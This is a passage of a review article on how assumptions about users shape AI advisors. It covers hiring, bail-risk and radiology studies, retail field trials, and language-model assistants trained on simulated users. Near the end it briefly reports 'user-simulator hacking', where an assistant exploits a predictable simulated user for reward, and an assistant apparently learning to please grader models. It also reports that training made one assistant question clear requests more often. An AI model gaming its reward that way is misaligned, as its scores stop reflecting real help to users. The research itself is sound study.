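McLaughlin and Spiess came closest to comparing user models directly. In their experiment, 1,083 participants each decided which of 25 fictional applicants to hire. The participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had the applicant's personality type, labeled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. A rational decision-maker who knew only the job, or only the personality type, would be right 76% of the time.

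The researchers designed four recommendation rules, each to be best under a different assumption about how people respond to recommendations. They randomly assigned participants to one of the rules or to no advice. Because they knew exactly how job and personality determined quality, only the assumptions about people could make the rules wrong.

| Rule | Assumed behavior | Correct decisions | Departures from advice |
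| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | None | 69.5% | None |
| Predictive | Follow all advice | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Triage | Follow all advice, and decide well without it | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | Decide alone on engineers, and follow advice on everyone else | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary triage | As above, and decide well when there is no advice | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Ordinary accuracy training would produce the predictive rule, which recommends hiring type-E applicants. The complementary rule recommends rejecting them, and the two rules agree on every other type. The published figures imply that three of the five type-E applicants are good, but two of those three are engineers, whom participants already knew to be good. Someone who followed every recommendation would be right 76% of the time with the predictive rule and 72% with the complementary rule. Participants did 5.4 points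 better with the complementary rule because they generally overrode its bad advice to reject type-E engineers. A developer who assumed that users follow every recommendation would have missed this gain.

The assumption that people decide well without advice was less accurate. Complementary triage is the best of the four rules for a rational user, who would make only one mistake in 25 decisions with it, but participants made about five. Without advice, they tended to hire applicants in proportion to their chance of being good. For example, 60% of the sales applicants were good, so someone who hired a random 60% of them would be right about 52% of the time, whereas hiring all of them would be right 60% of the time.

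Both triage rules give no recommendation for types B and C, where the other two rules recommend hiring. Withholding the recommendation raised accuracy by 2.6 points relative to the predictive rule, but complementary triage scored 1.5 points below the complementary rule, a difference within the margin of error. One possible reason is that a recommendation to hire was stronger evidence under the complementary rule, so there was less to gain by withholding it. The predictive rule recommends hiring every type except A, while the complementary rule also excludes type E.

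Participants could see how their rule turned personality types into recommendations, which few real users can. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The differences between rules were clearer among those who answered every question correctly, and mostly insignificant among the rest.

McLaughlin and Spiess did not test their max-min rule on a separate group, but they used the unassisted participants' mistakes to calculate what it would have recommended. The rule matches the predictive one if the developer assumes that people are somewhat more likely to comply when they would otherwise be wrong, and the complementary one if the developer assumes that they are much more likely to. It would therefore have led to 76.2% accuracy under the first assumption and 81.6% under the second, compared with 69.5% for people without assistance.

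### Training for the cases where people are unsure

In the hiring experiment, the researchers wrote the rules by hand. Mahmood and colleagues trained an image classifier for people who follow advice when they are unsure of their own answer, and tested it with 130 people. They weighted each training image by 1 minus people's confidence about it. They used the rate at which people in a pilot study agreed on an image as a stand-in for confidence, and a second network estimated this rate for the rest of the training images.

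Each participant classified 18 WoofNette pictures with help from either the behavior-aware advisor or an ordinary one. The figures below for unaided participants come from the pilot study, which used different images.

| | Unaided people | Ordinary advisor alone | Behavior-aware advisor alone | Team with ordinary advisor | Team with behavior-aware advisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
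| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All images | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The behavior-aware advisor was six points less accurate than the ordinary advisor but improved the team's accuracy by seven points. People behaved much as the user model assumed. On objects, people with the behavior-aware advisor did as well as unaided people, even though 37% of its recommendations were wrong. The ordinary advisor would be better on average only if more than about 54% of users accepted every recommendation and the rest behaved like the participants. In the WoofNette simulation by Amin and colleagues, that threshold was about 27%.

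The paper's trust model would predict that people stop listening to an advisor that often contradicts them on easy pictures. The results show no sign of this. On dogs, the ordinary advisor was 15 points better than unaided people, and teams gained nine of those points, or 60%. The behavior-aware advisor was 25 points better, and teams gained 18 points, or 72%. However, 18 pictures may be too few for people to lose trust.

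The experiment can't show how the advisors would have performed if the model of when people feel unsure had been wrong. Mahmood and colleagues explored this in simulated college admissions by training advisors for one distribution of confidence thresholds and pairing them with users who had another. In most cases, the mismatched advisors still clearly beat the ordinary one. The exception was a population whose thresholds tended to be either very low or very high, so users accepted almost no advice or almost all of it.

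Like Amin and colleagues, they stopped training both advisors early, so the trial doesn't show that a developer should prefer a behavior-aware advisor to the most accurate one available. In additional simulations, behavior-aware training did better at a range of accuracy levels, though by varying amounts.

### Giving advice only when it should help

A developer can also leave the advisor unchanged and learn when to show its advice. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this with 1,096 people in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. For each of 50 criminal defendants, participants first estimated the risk, from 0% to 100%, that the defendant would break the terms of their release before trial. A learned policy then determined whether participants saw an algorithm's estimate.

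Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 predictions by 250 earlier participants, labeling each case by whether the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person. The policy predicts when the advice is better than the person's answer but not whether the person will accept it. In effect, it assumes that showing people better advice helps them.

| When people saw the advice | Score (1 minus squared error) | Acceptance of advice that differed from their answer |
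| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.719 | None |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The learned policy showed advice in 37% of cases and improved on constant advice by 0.011, although the algorithm alone still scored about 0.80. When scored by plain distance from the truth instead, people with the learned policy reached 0.622, ahead of people given constant advice (0.578) and the algorithm alone (about 0.60).

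The most surprising result was that people were much more likely to follow advice when they saw it less often. A developer who measured acceptance while showing advice on every case would have predicted a rate of about 30% for the selective advisor, but the actual rate was over 70%. Within the group that saw advice at random, people who happened to see less of it were also more likely to follow it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, but caution that other differences may explain part of the gap between groups. For instance, people who always saw the advice learned to make initial predictions closer to the algorithm's, so they may have felt strongly about the disagreements that remained.

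Here, over-acceptance did not visibly hurt the learned policy's results, because that policy mostly showed advice when it was better than the person's own answer. But higher acceptance alone was not enough to raise scores. People shown advice at random accepted it more than twice as often as people always shown it, but scored lower.

Always showing people advice also changed the predictions they made before seeing it. Without advice, participants predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their predictions were on average. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting it. Under the learned policy, participants still predicted zero 11.0% of the time. A developer who assumes that people's unaided performance is fixed would miss this effect.

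Whether the learned policy is an improvement also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Noti and Chen classed predictions above 30% as high risk. With constant advice, there were false alarms for 38.0% of the defendants who kept to their terms, and the learned policy reduced this to 22.9%. But it also raised the share of violators classed as low risk from 41.8% to 51.4%. Given how common violations were, constant advice would be better if missing a violator were more than three or four times as bad as a false alarm.

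### Predicting the result before the trial

Agarwal and colleagues used one experiment to predict the results of another. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether 30 statements were true, each accompanied by GPT-4o's calibrated estimate. The researchers used the answers to estimate the accuracy curve H and calculate the best policy and several alternatives. They then preregistered the design of the second stage. The amendment to their plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), specified 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements under every policy.

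| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People decide without seeing estimates | 67.3% |
| People see one of three probability levels | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o decides everything | 73.3% |
| People always see the exact estimate | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o decides when confident, and people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o decides when confident, and people see the estimate for the rest | 75.1% |

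These figures show how much accuracy is lost by assuming that users are rational. A rational person who sees any estimate does at least as well as the AI, so a developer who assumes rationality would never automate a decision. Always showing people the estimate gives a predicted accuracy of 73.5%, which is 1.6 points lower than if the confident cases were automated. A developer who assumed that people add nothing would automate everything and lose 1.8 points.

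People added something when GPT-4o's estimates were uncertain. When it put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. They were considerably overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

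The second stage tested all the policies in the table except full automation. The ranking held, but the largest error was 1.6 points, as big as the predicted advantage of the best policy over always showing the estimate. The first stage alone therefore could not have settled a difference that small. It was more than adequate for deciding whether people should see estimates at all, which made a difference of about six points.

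### Have people tried a robust advisor?

None of these trials randomly assigned people to either an advisor trained for a range of users or one trained for a single user model. Mahmood and colleagues came closest, because their weights are best for users whose confidence thresholds are spread evenly over the whole range. But they compared their advisor with one trained for accuracy, not one trained for a specific threshold.

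*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compares a financial advisor that always gives advice with one that is silent on two of eight tasks. Both advisors give only correct advice, to isolate the effect of silence. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants make forecasts as city managers. The experiment compares a company advisor's ordinary advice with advice shifted to counteract a second AI that the user may consult.

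*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* comes closest to testing robust training with real people, using a coordination game. A person and an AI move around a grid at the same time, without communicating, and score if they reach goals of the same shape. The researchers randomly assigned 400 people to one of five AI partners, and each person played 30 games.

The researchers trained one partner with copies of itself, which amounts to assuming that people play optimally. They trained a second with a model of human behavior fitted to earlier games, and a third with a model of people who also infer the AI's goal from its moves. The other two trained with a varied population of simulated partners, each using a different method, so that they could cope with unfamiliar teammates. Before the trial, the researchers paired each of the five with three simulated users. The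 last two columns below are calculated from the scores of these pairs.

| How the AI partner trained | Optimal user | User from the behavior model | User who infers goals | Worst score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With copies of itself | 0.625 | 0.490 | 0.641 | 0.490 | 0.143 |
| With a varied population (first method) | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.626 | 0.578 | 0.142 |
| With a varied population (second method) | 0.613 | 0.593 | 0.648 | 0.593 | 0.119 |
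| With the behavior model | 0.525 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.525 | 0.110 |
| With users who infer goals | 0.618 | 0.576 | 0.768 | 0.576 | 0.058 |

Over these three users, max-min selects the second population-trained partner, and minimax regret selects the partner trained with users who infer goals. Real people did significantly better with the partner selected by minimax regret than with any other, and worst with the partner trained with copies of itself. Their results with the first population-trained partner did not differ significantly from their results with the second or with the partner trained with the behavior model.

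Training with a varied population therefore protected against the mistake of assuming optimal users, without any human data. It did not work as well as training with a user model that captured how people responded to their partner. If people had behaved like the behavior model's simulated users, the winning partner would have done worse than both population-trained ones. The behavior model predicted 79% of people's moves in held-out games from the original experiment, but only 73% when people played with the five new partners.

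## Field data from deployed recommendation systems

Field data come from people doing their own jobs, sometimes for years, whereas people in experiments usually work with an advisor for a single session and have little at stake. But field data are scarcer. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviews 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, only 68 of which took place in real-world settings.

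User models commonly assume that people accept advice at a constant rate, use the advisor's confidence rationally, resemble one another, or behave the same way over time. Field data can contradict these assumptions, but the records often don't show why people rejected advice, or whether people whose choices matched it were following it.

### Merchants who override most recommendations

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with a retailer of automobile replacement parts. A tool flagged products for removal from individual stores, and merchants could override it to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. Merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, and their overrides lowered the profitability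 of the flagged products by 5.77% on average.

Merchants' overrides of the tool's recommendations raised profits on growth-stage products and lowered them on mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that merchants have information the tool lacks when a product has little sales history. This contradicts the assumption that users are equally skilled on every case. Letting merchants override only on growth-stage products would have been more profitable than letting them override on all products or none, if the restriction hadn't otherwise changed their behavior.

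In the adherence-aware model, the override rate gives only an upper limit on the adherence level θ, while robust planning needs a lower limit. Merchants left about 29% of the recommendations in place, but they might have removed some of those products anyway. If they would have removed 20% of the flagged products without the tool, θ is only about 11%, because 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.20 ≈ 0.29.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared full automation with a system that let merchants adjust the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. The adjustments raised profitability by 4.92%. Yet merchants intervened about as often as in the first experiment, changing the forecast for 72% to 82% of products in the groups with published figures. How often people override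 a system is therefore a poor guide to whether their overrides help. The results may differ because merchants in the second experiment corrected an input and left the final calculation to the algorithm.

Among established products, these merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of high-margin products and 79% of low-margin ones, but the changes raised profits only on the high-margin ones. Nearly all of the net gain came from the fifth of products with the highest gross margins. Because merchants overrode forecasts at almost the same rate in both groups, the assumption that people choose rationally when to rely on their own judgment fails here. However, unhelpful changes to low-margin forecasts cost little, so merchants had little reason to avoid them.

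Overrides may rest on information the system lacks, such as a merchant's knowledge that a rival shop is about to close. But even good information does not guarantee a better forecast. Kesavan and colleagues explain why with a standard formula:

variance of the new error = variance of the old error + variance of the adjustment + 2 × covariance of the old error and the adjustment

If the merchant doesn't change the average bias, adjustments help only when their covariance with the forecast errors is below minus half the variance of the adjustments. Suppose the forecast errors and the adjustments both have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is −0.4. The merchant clearly knows something, because the adjustments tend to go in the right direction, but they add 100 to the error variance and remove only 80, so the forecast gets worse. In the experiment, adjustments added about 2,361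 and removed about 4,130, so the forecasts clearly improved.

Forecasters eventually learn what demand was, but for most other decisions nobody observes what the rejected advice would have led to, so a log of overrides can't show whether they were mistakes. A company can test this by blocking some overrides at random, as the automobile parts retailer did. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues also ran two field experiments to measure how managers' price overrides affect commercial performance at Zalando, an online retailer that sets most of its prices by algorithm.

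### Larger boxes at Alibaba

Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, tested whether adjusting advice to workers' predicted behavior works in practice. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm prescribes which items workers should pack, in what order and in which box. It is designed to fill boxes tightly, but workers sometimes switch to a larger box, which uses more time and material.

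The researchers trained a model to predict these switches. When it gave an order a switch probability above 50%, the new algorithm recommended a larger box from the start (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*). Over two weeks in 2018, the researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm, in an experiment with 757 workers and 782,360 packages.

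| Published figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 5.8% | Share of all packages on which workers deviate from the original algorithm |
| 29.5% to 23.8% | Share of targeted packages that workers moved to a larger box, under the old and new algorithms |
| 19.3% | The same fall, as a percentage of 29.5% |
| 4.5% | Reduction in average packing time, for targeted packages only |

The assumption of constant acceptance fails. Workers deviated from the recommended box on about one package in 17 overall, but switched to a larger box on almost one in three of the targeted packages. These rates imply that the algorithm targeted no more than about a fifth of all packages, since otherwise the switches on targeted packages alone would exceed the overall rate. Total packing time therefore fell by much less than 4.5%, unless the targeted packages took far longer to pack than the others.

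The fall in switching is weaker evidence of success than the fall in packing time. If the algorithm recommends the box that a worker would have chosen anyway, switching falls without any change in what the worker does. Alibaba cares directly about packing time.

The adjustment also used extra material. Under the old algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for about 70 of every 100 targeted packages. If the new algorithm enlarged the box for all 100, many of those 70 used more material than necessary. Miller reports that the time saved was worth more than the extra material and that the new algorithm could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year. The experiment therefore supports adjusting advice even when the prediction is often wrong about individual cases, provided the adjustment is cheap.

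How a developer should respond to a deviation depends on why the worker deviated. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* distinguishes information deviations, where workers have found a better solution than the algorithm, from complexity deviations, where they are unwilling or unable to carry out the instruction exactly. For example, the original algorithm did not account for items that fold, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. A developer should learn from such workers instead of trying to make them comply. The new algorithm was designed to address switches to larger boxes, which mostly wasted time and material.

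The experiment could not show how workers would respond if they received only the new advice. The researchers randomized orders rather than workers, so the same person could receive advice from both algorithms in one shift. If workers' trust depends on the advisor as a whole, as McLaughlin and Spiess argue it can, any change in trust would affect both groups of orders, and the comparison would miss part of it. This limitation is common, and 52 of the 274 trials in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* randomized individual decisions.

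A company can try to change how people respond to advice instead of adapting the advice to them. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied price recommendations to managers at the fashion chain Zara. Adherence depended on the product and on whether the company or a franchisee owned the store, so neither a constant rate nor a single type of user describes it. The pattern suggested that managers noticed stock and sales more than revenue. Two interventions that drew attention to revenue increased adherence and revenue. An adherence level measured before such an intervention would soon be out of date afterwards.

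### Radiologists and an AI for blood clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A large academic health system introduced the AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The AI marks each scan as positive or negative without stating its confidence, so the data can't show whether radiologists use an AI's confidence rationally.

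Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans the AI flagged and found none in 97% of the scans it did not flag. The researchers conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. But two readers who never saw each other's answers could produce almost the same figures. Suppose 10% of scans show a clot, and the radiologist and the AI each detect 92% of clots and wrongly report one in 1% of the other scans. If their errors are independent, they agree on 84% of the flagged scans, 98% of the unflagged ones, and 96.7% of all scans, which matches the overall rate in the study. Agreement is lower on flagged scans because clots are rare, so errors make up a larger share of positive results than of negative ones.

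Other figures suggest that radiologists often reached the diagnosis on their own. The typical radiologist had opened the scan before 99.7% of alerts arrived. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.11% of scans before the rollout and 10.25% after it. The diagnosis rate would stay the same if everyone ignored the AI, but also if the AI prevented as many diagnoses as it added. A developer who treated the 84% as an acceptance rate could therefore be badly wrong.

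Five years after the rollout, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the AI's positive flags, while the one at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Chance could explain much of this spread. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and the AI flagged about 11% of scans, which makes roughly seven flags a year. If every radiologist had a 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about 30% of those with seven flags would reject none, and about 9% would reject three or more.

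Comparisons between groups give some evidence of real differences. Male radiologists rejected 18.0% of positive flags on average and female radiologists 11.6%, although this gap is only just statistically significant. Experience had no clear effect.

Agreement with the AI also varied with how often radiologists hovered their pointer over its highlighted image. The quarters with the lowest and highest hover rates each agreed with 81% of positive flags, compared with 91% for the quarter with the second-highest rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypass the alerts while the most engaged examine them critically. A user model based only on agreement rates would treat the least and most engaged radiologists as identical, though they might respond very differently to a better or worse advisor.

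The researchers also checked whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed, using patients who had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's positive flag. In 65% of those cases, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan, and in 31% both found one. This suggests that many rejections were justified. But doctors decide which patients to scan again, only 3.8% of all patients returned within that time, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

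### Acceptance over months of use

Few researchers follow users for long. Researchers observed people for more than one episode in only 11 of the 50 works reviewed in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026).

The five years of radiology data contradict the assumption of stable behavior. Radiologists rejected about 30% of positive flags in the first year after rollout but only about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly leveled off. A developer who fitted a user model to the first year would have overestimated later rejections by about 18 percentage points. If rejections fell because radiologists became more willing to follow the AI, the result is over-acceptance, the type of error that most simulation tests leave out.

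Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its flags carefully. Hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and legal liability. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, although a developer would welcome radiologists learning from outcomes and want to prevent careless checking.

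Some of the fall may not reflect a change in individual behavior. The average radiologist appears in the data for only 1.7 years of the AI period, so many of those working later were probably not there at the start. The sites also adopted the AI at different times. If radiologists had simply begun to accept flags they used to reject, the diagnosis rate should have risen by about two percentage points, since the AI flagged about 11% of scans. The monthly rate shows no such rise, but it varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide one.

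An organization can also deliberately change how often users accept advice. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, introduced a language-model tool called AI Consult that gives clinicians green, yellow or red responses. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports how often cases were "left in red", meaning that a severe warning remained unresolved. For a comparison group, the tool ran without showing its output. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer cases in red than those who couldn't. Penda then added measures such as weekly coaching by colleagues, and the rate fell substantially.

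Unlike the radiology figures, the Penda data include a comparison group whose alerts were hidden, which shows how often clinicians resolve a problem without a warning. The groups differed little in the first month, so the alerts initially changed few decisions, whatever the overall rate of agreement was.

Programmers also seem to hand over more control with experience. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve its actions one by one or let it proceed automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026, which found that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that the share grows with experience. Approving an agent's actions is not quite the same as accepting advice, but in both cases we can ask how often people check the AI's output.

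Comparing new and experienced users can mislead because people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) followed a tool that helps hospital staff search patient records. Monthly retention was 59.8% after one month, 47.5% after three and 45.9% after six, although fewer groups of users had started early enough to be included in the later figures.

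Suppose an advisor starts with 100 users, half of whom accept 80% of its advice and half 20%. After six months, 40 of the first group and six of the second still use it. If everyone receives the same amount of advice, average acceptance has risen from 50% to 72%, even though no one has changed how often they accept it. To detect a change in users' behavior, the developer has to compare the same people at both times.

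## Language-model assistants trained on simulated users

Training a conversational assistant by trial and error takes thousands of conversations. Old conversations are of limited use because users would have answered a new version of the assistant differently, and recruiting people for new ones would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use a second language model as the user model, having it play the user in these conversations. If this simulated user patiently answers every question, the assistant learns to act as if users are patient. The user models in earlier sections were mostly formulas or fitted probabilities. A language model's assumptions about people are harder to check because they are spread through everything it writes.

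### CollabLLM step by step

Developers often train assistants by rewarding each reply separately. A reply that guesses what the user wants can then score higher than one that asks, because a question does not complete the task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply according to how the rest of the conversation goes. Their method works as follows:

1. The assistant writes several possible replies to the user's latest message.
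2. For each reply, a simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns. The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini, with a goal that the assistant can't see and instructions to behave like a typical user.
3. A formula scores each continuation, and the average score becomes the reward for the original reply.
4. An update makes replies with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. One version does this by comparing pairs of replies to the same message.

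The formula resembles team utility, since it also subtracts a cost for the user's effort:

score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Task success could mean that a program passes its tests. Tokens are the pieces of text that the user has to read and write, and λ is now the penalty for each one. The judge is another language model, which rates how engaging the conversation was on a scale from 0 to 1.

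In a hypothetical example, an assistant gets a task right 50% of the time if it answers immediately, and 80% of the time if it asks a question first and the user replies. With a simulated user who always replies, answering immediately is worth 0.50 and asking is worth 0.75, after subtracting 0.05 for the extra reading and writing, so the assistant learns to ask. But answering immediately would have been better if more than about 31% of real users give up when they see a question.

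Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on three kinds of task. The table shows results for the version that keeps generating new conversations while it learns from pairs of replies.

| Task | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing (similarity to a target document, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding (programs that pass) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
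| Math (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The same model played the user in training and in these tests, so the user model was correct by construction. Then 201 real people each wrote a document with one of the three versions. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the untrained model, so training on a simulated user can help real users.

The study couldn't show whether people lose patience with the assistant, because participants had to continue for at least eight turns. People may well lose patience, because training also made the assistant question clear requests more often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10% before training, and on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

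### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. The user has instructions about what to ask for, and the assistant succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state. The assistant was always the same, so only the user changed.

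| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o playing the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give all their details at once, whereas people gave them gradually. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to blame the assistant, while simulated users politely tried something else. The researchers counted words and phrases, so they can't tie these reactions to particular mistakes. The assistant's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

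A better language model isn't necessarily a better simulated user. *OdysSim* (2026) finds that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are among the weakest at behaving like customers, probably because their training made them helpful and agreeable. Correcting a simulator with instructions is also hard. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

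The measure of success can be wrong too. People thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures. They also judged 33% of the conversations it counted as successes to be failures or only partly successful. People can misjudge success because they don't see the database, but an assistant trained on the benchmark's score would not be learning to satisfy them.

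Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant's success on the τ-bench shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the user. They then had people play the user in 18 of the tasks, and the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. This figure isn't comparable with the first two, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks from six levels of difficulty so that the simulated average would be 50%.

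The overall gap was about five points, but it was larger for some groups of tasks. The assistant succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance may explain part of this, because the researchers sorted the tasks using five runs each. If the assistant's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs.

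### Rankings of assistants

A simulator that overstates every assistant's score by ten points still ranks them correctly, so it can be used to choose between them. Neither of these τ-bench studies can show whether simulated users produce the correct ranking, because neither tested several assistants with real users.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users' ratings of assistants with real people's. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a math problem or a document, then rated the assistant. They had simulated users do the same tasks and compared the two sets of ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With a basic simulated user, the correlation was 0.61 for math and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the person's knowledge, preferences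 and writing habits raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. In math tutoring, the profiles also shortened the simulated users' average message from about 90 words to 24, closer to the human average of 16.

Simulated users therefore ranked the assistants roughly as people did, but the rankings differed enough to reverse close comparisons. The results may also somewhat overstate how closely the simulator matches people, because the researchers extracted each profile from the human conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce, and a developer has no such profile for a future user.

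Agreement on rankings can also miss serious flaws in a simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers deliberately made simulators favor certain agents, yet a measure of ranking agreement that runs from −1 to 1 fell by only 0.04. With nine agents, reversing a single pair would lower such a measure by about 0.06.

A simulated user's errors matter more when it is used to train assistants than when it is used to rank them, because training pushes the assistant toward whatever behavior the simulator rewards. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls the result "user-simulator hacking". In its experiment, one assistant trained with a simulated user that gave nearly the same responses every time, and another trained with a more varied one. The first earned higher rewards in training, but its performance with other simulated users declined as training went on, while the second's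 did not decline.

### Training with one user and testing with another

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a wrong user model in this field. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. Some copies trained with a language model told to play a user, either with basic instructions or with added personas such as an impatient customer. Another trained with a model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots. The researchers then paired every assistant with every simulated user, including a second fine-tuned one that had not been used in training. The table shows ratings out of 100 for some of these pairs.

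| Assistant trained with | Basic role-play user | Role-play user with personas | Fine-tuned user | New fine-tuned user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No simulated user | 68.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with personas | 87.6 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user is the best or tied for best in every column, so average, max-min and minimax regret would all select it. Training for more realistic users did not reduce performance with the easy ones here.

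Suh and colleagues also had 283 people write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and preferred it to the one trained with basic role-play 57.3% of the time. They chose the role-play assistant over the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance.

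In the table, however, basic role-play training raised the rating by 12 points even with the fine-tuned users. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator would therefore have predicted an improvement that people did not notice. One likely reason is that the same language models graded the conversations in training and in this test, so the assistant may have learned to write responses that those models rate highly.

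CollabLLM also used a role-play user, yet people liked the result. The studies differ in their assistants, their rewards and how they compared the assistants. In the study by Suh and colleagues, both assistants continued from whichever reply the person chose, so if one asked a useful question, the other benefited from the answer. This may have hidden some of the value of planning ahead.

A fine-tuned simulator isn't always better than a role-playing model. Zhou and colleagues tested a fine-tuned simulator, UserLM-8B, and found it less like real customers than most of the role-playing models in their main comparison. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator that sounds like a chatbot user is probably enough for training an assistant to help with essays, but a simulated customer must also remember an order number and stick to a goal.

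Several projects now train better simulators. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained with the paper's simulators met more of the requirements in a benchmark built from real requests than assistants trained with the other simulators compared. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests its assistants on nine simulated users but not on people, and warns that simulators from different companies may share the same biases.

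Developers can also train assistants with a mixture of easy and difficult simulated users. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made users difficult by replacing about 40% of the sentences they wrote with a marker for inaudible speech before the assistant saw them. The table shows how often assistants completed booking tasks.

| Training method | Users in training | Full messages | 40% hidden |
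| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Full messages | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Standard | 40% hidden | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Standard | Mixture | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Modified | Full messages | 88.1% | 80.8% |
| Modified | 40% hidden | 87.1% | 81.5% |

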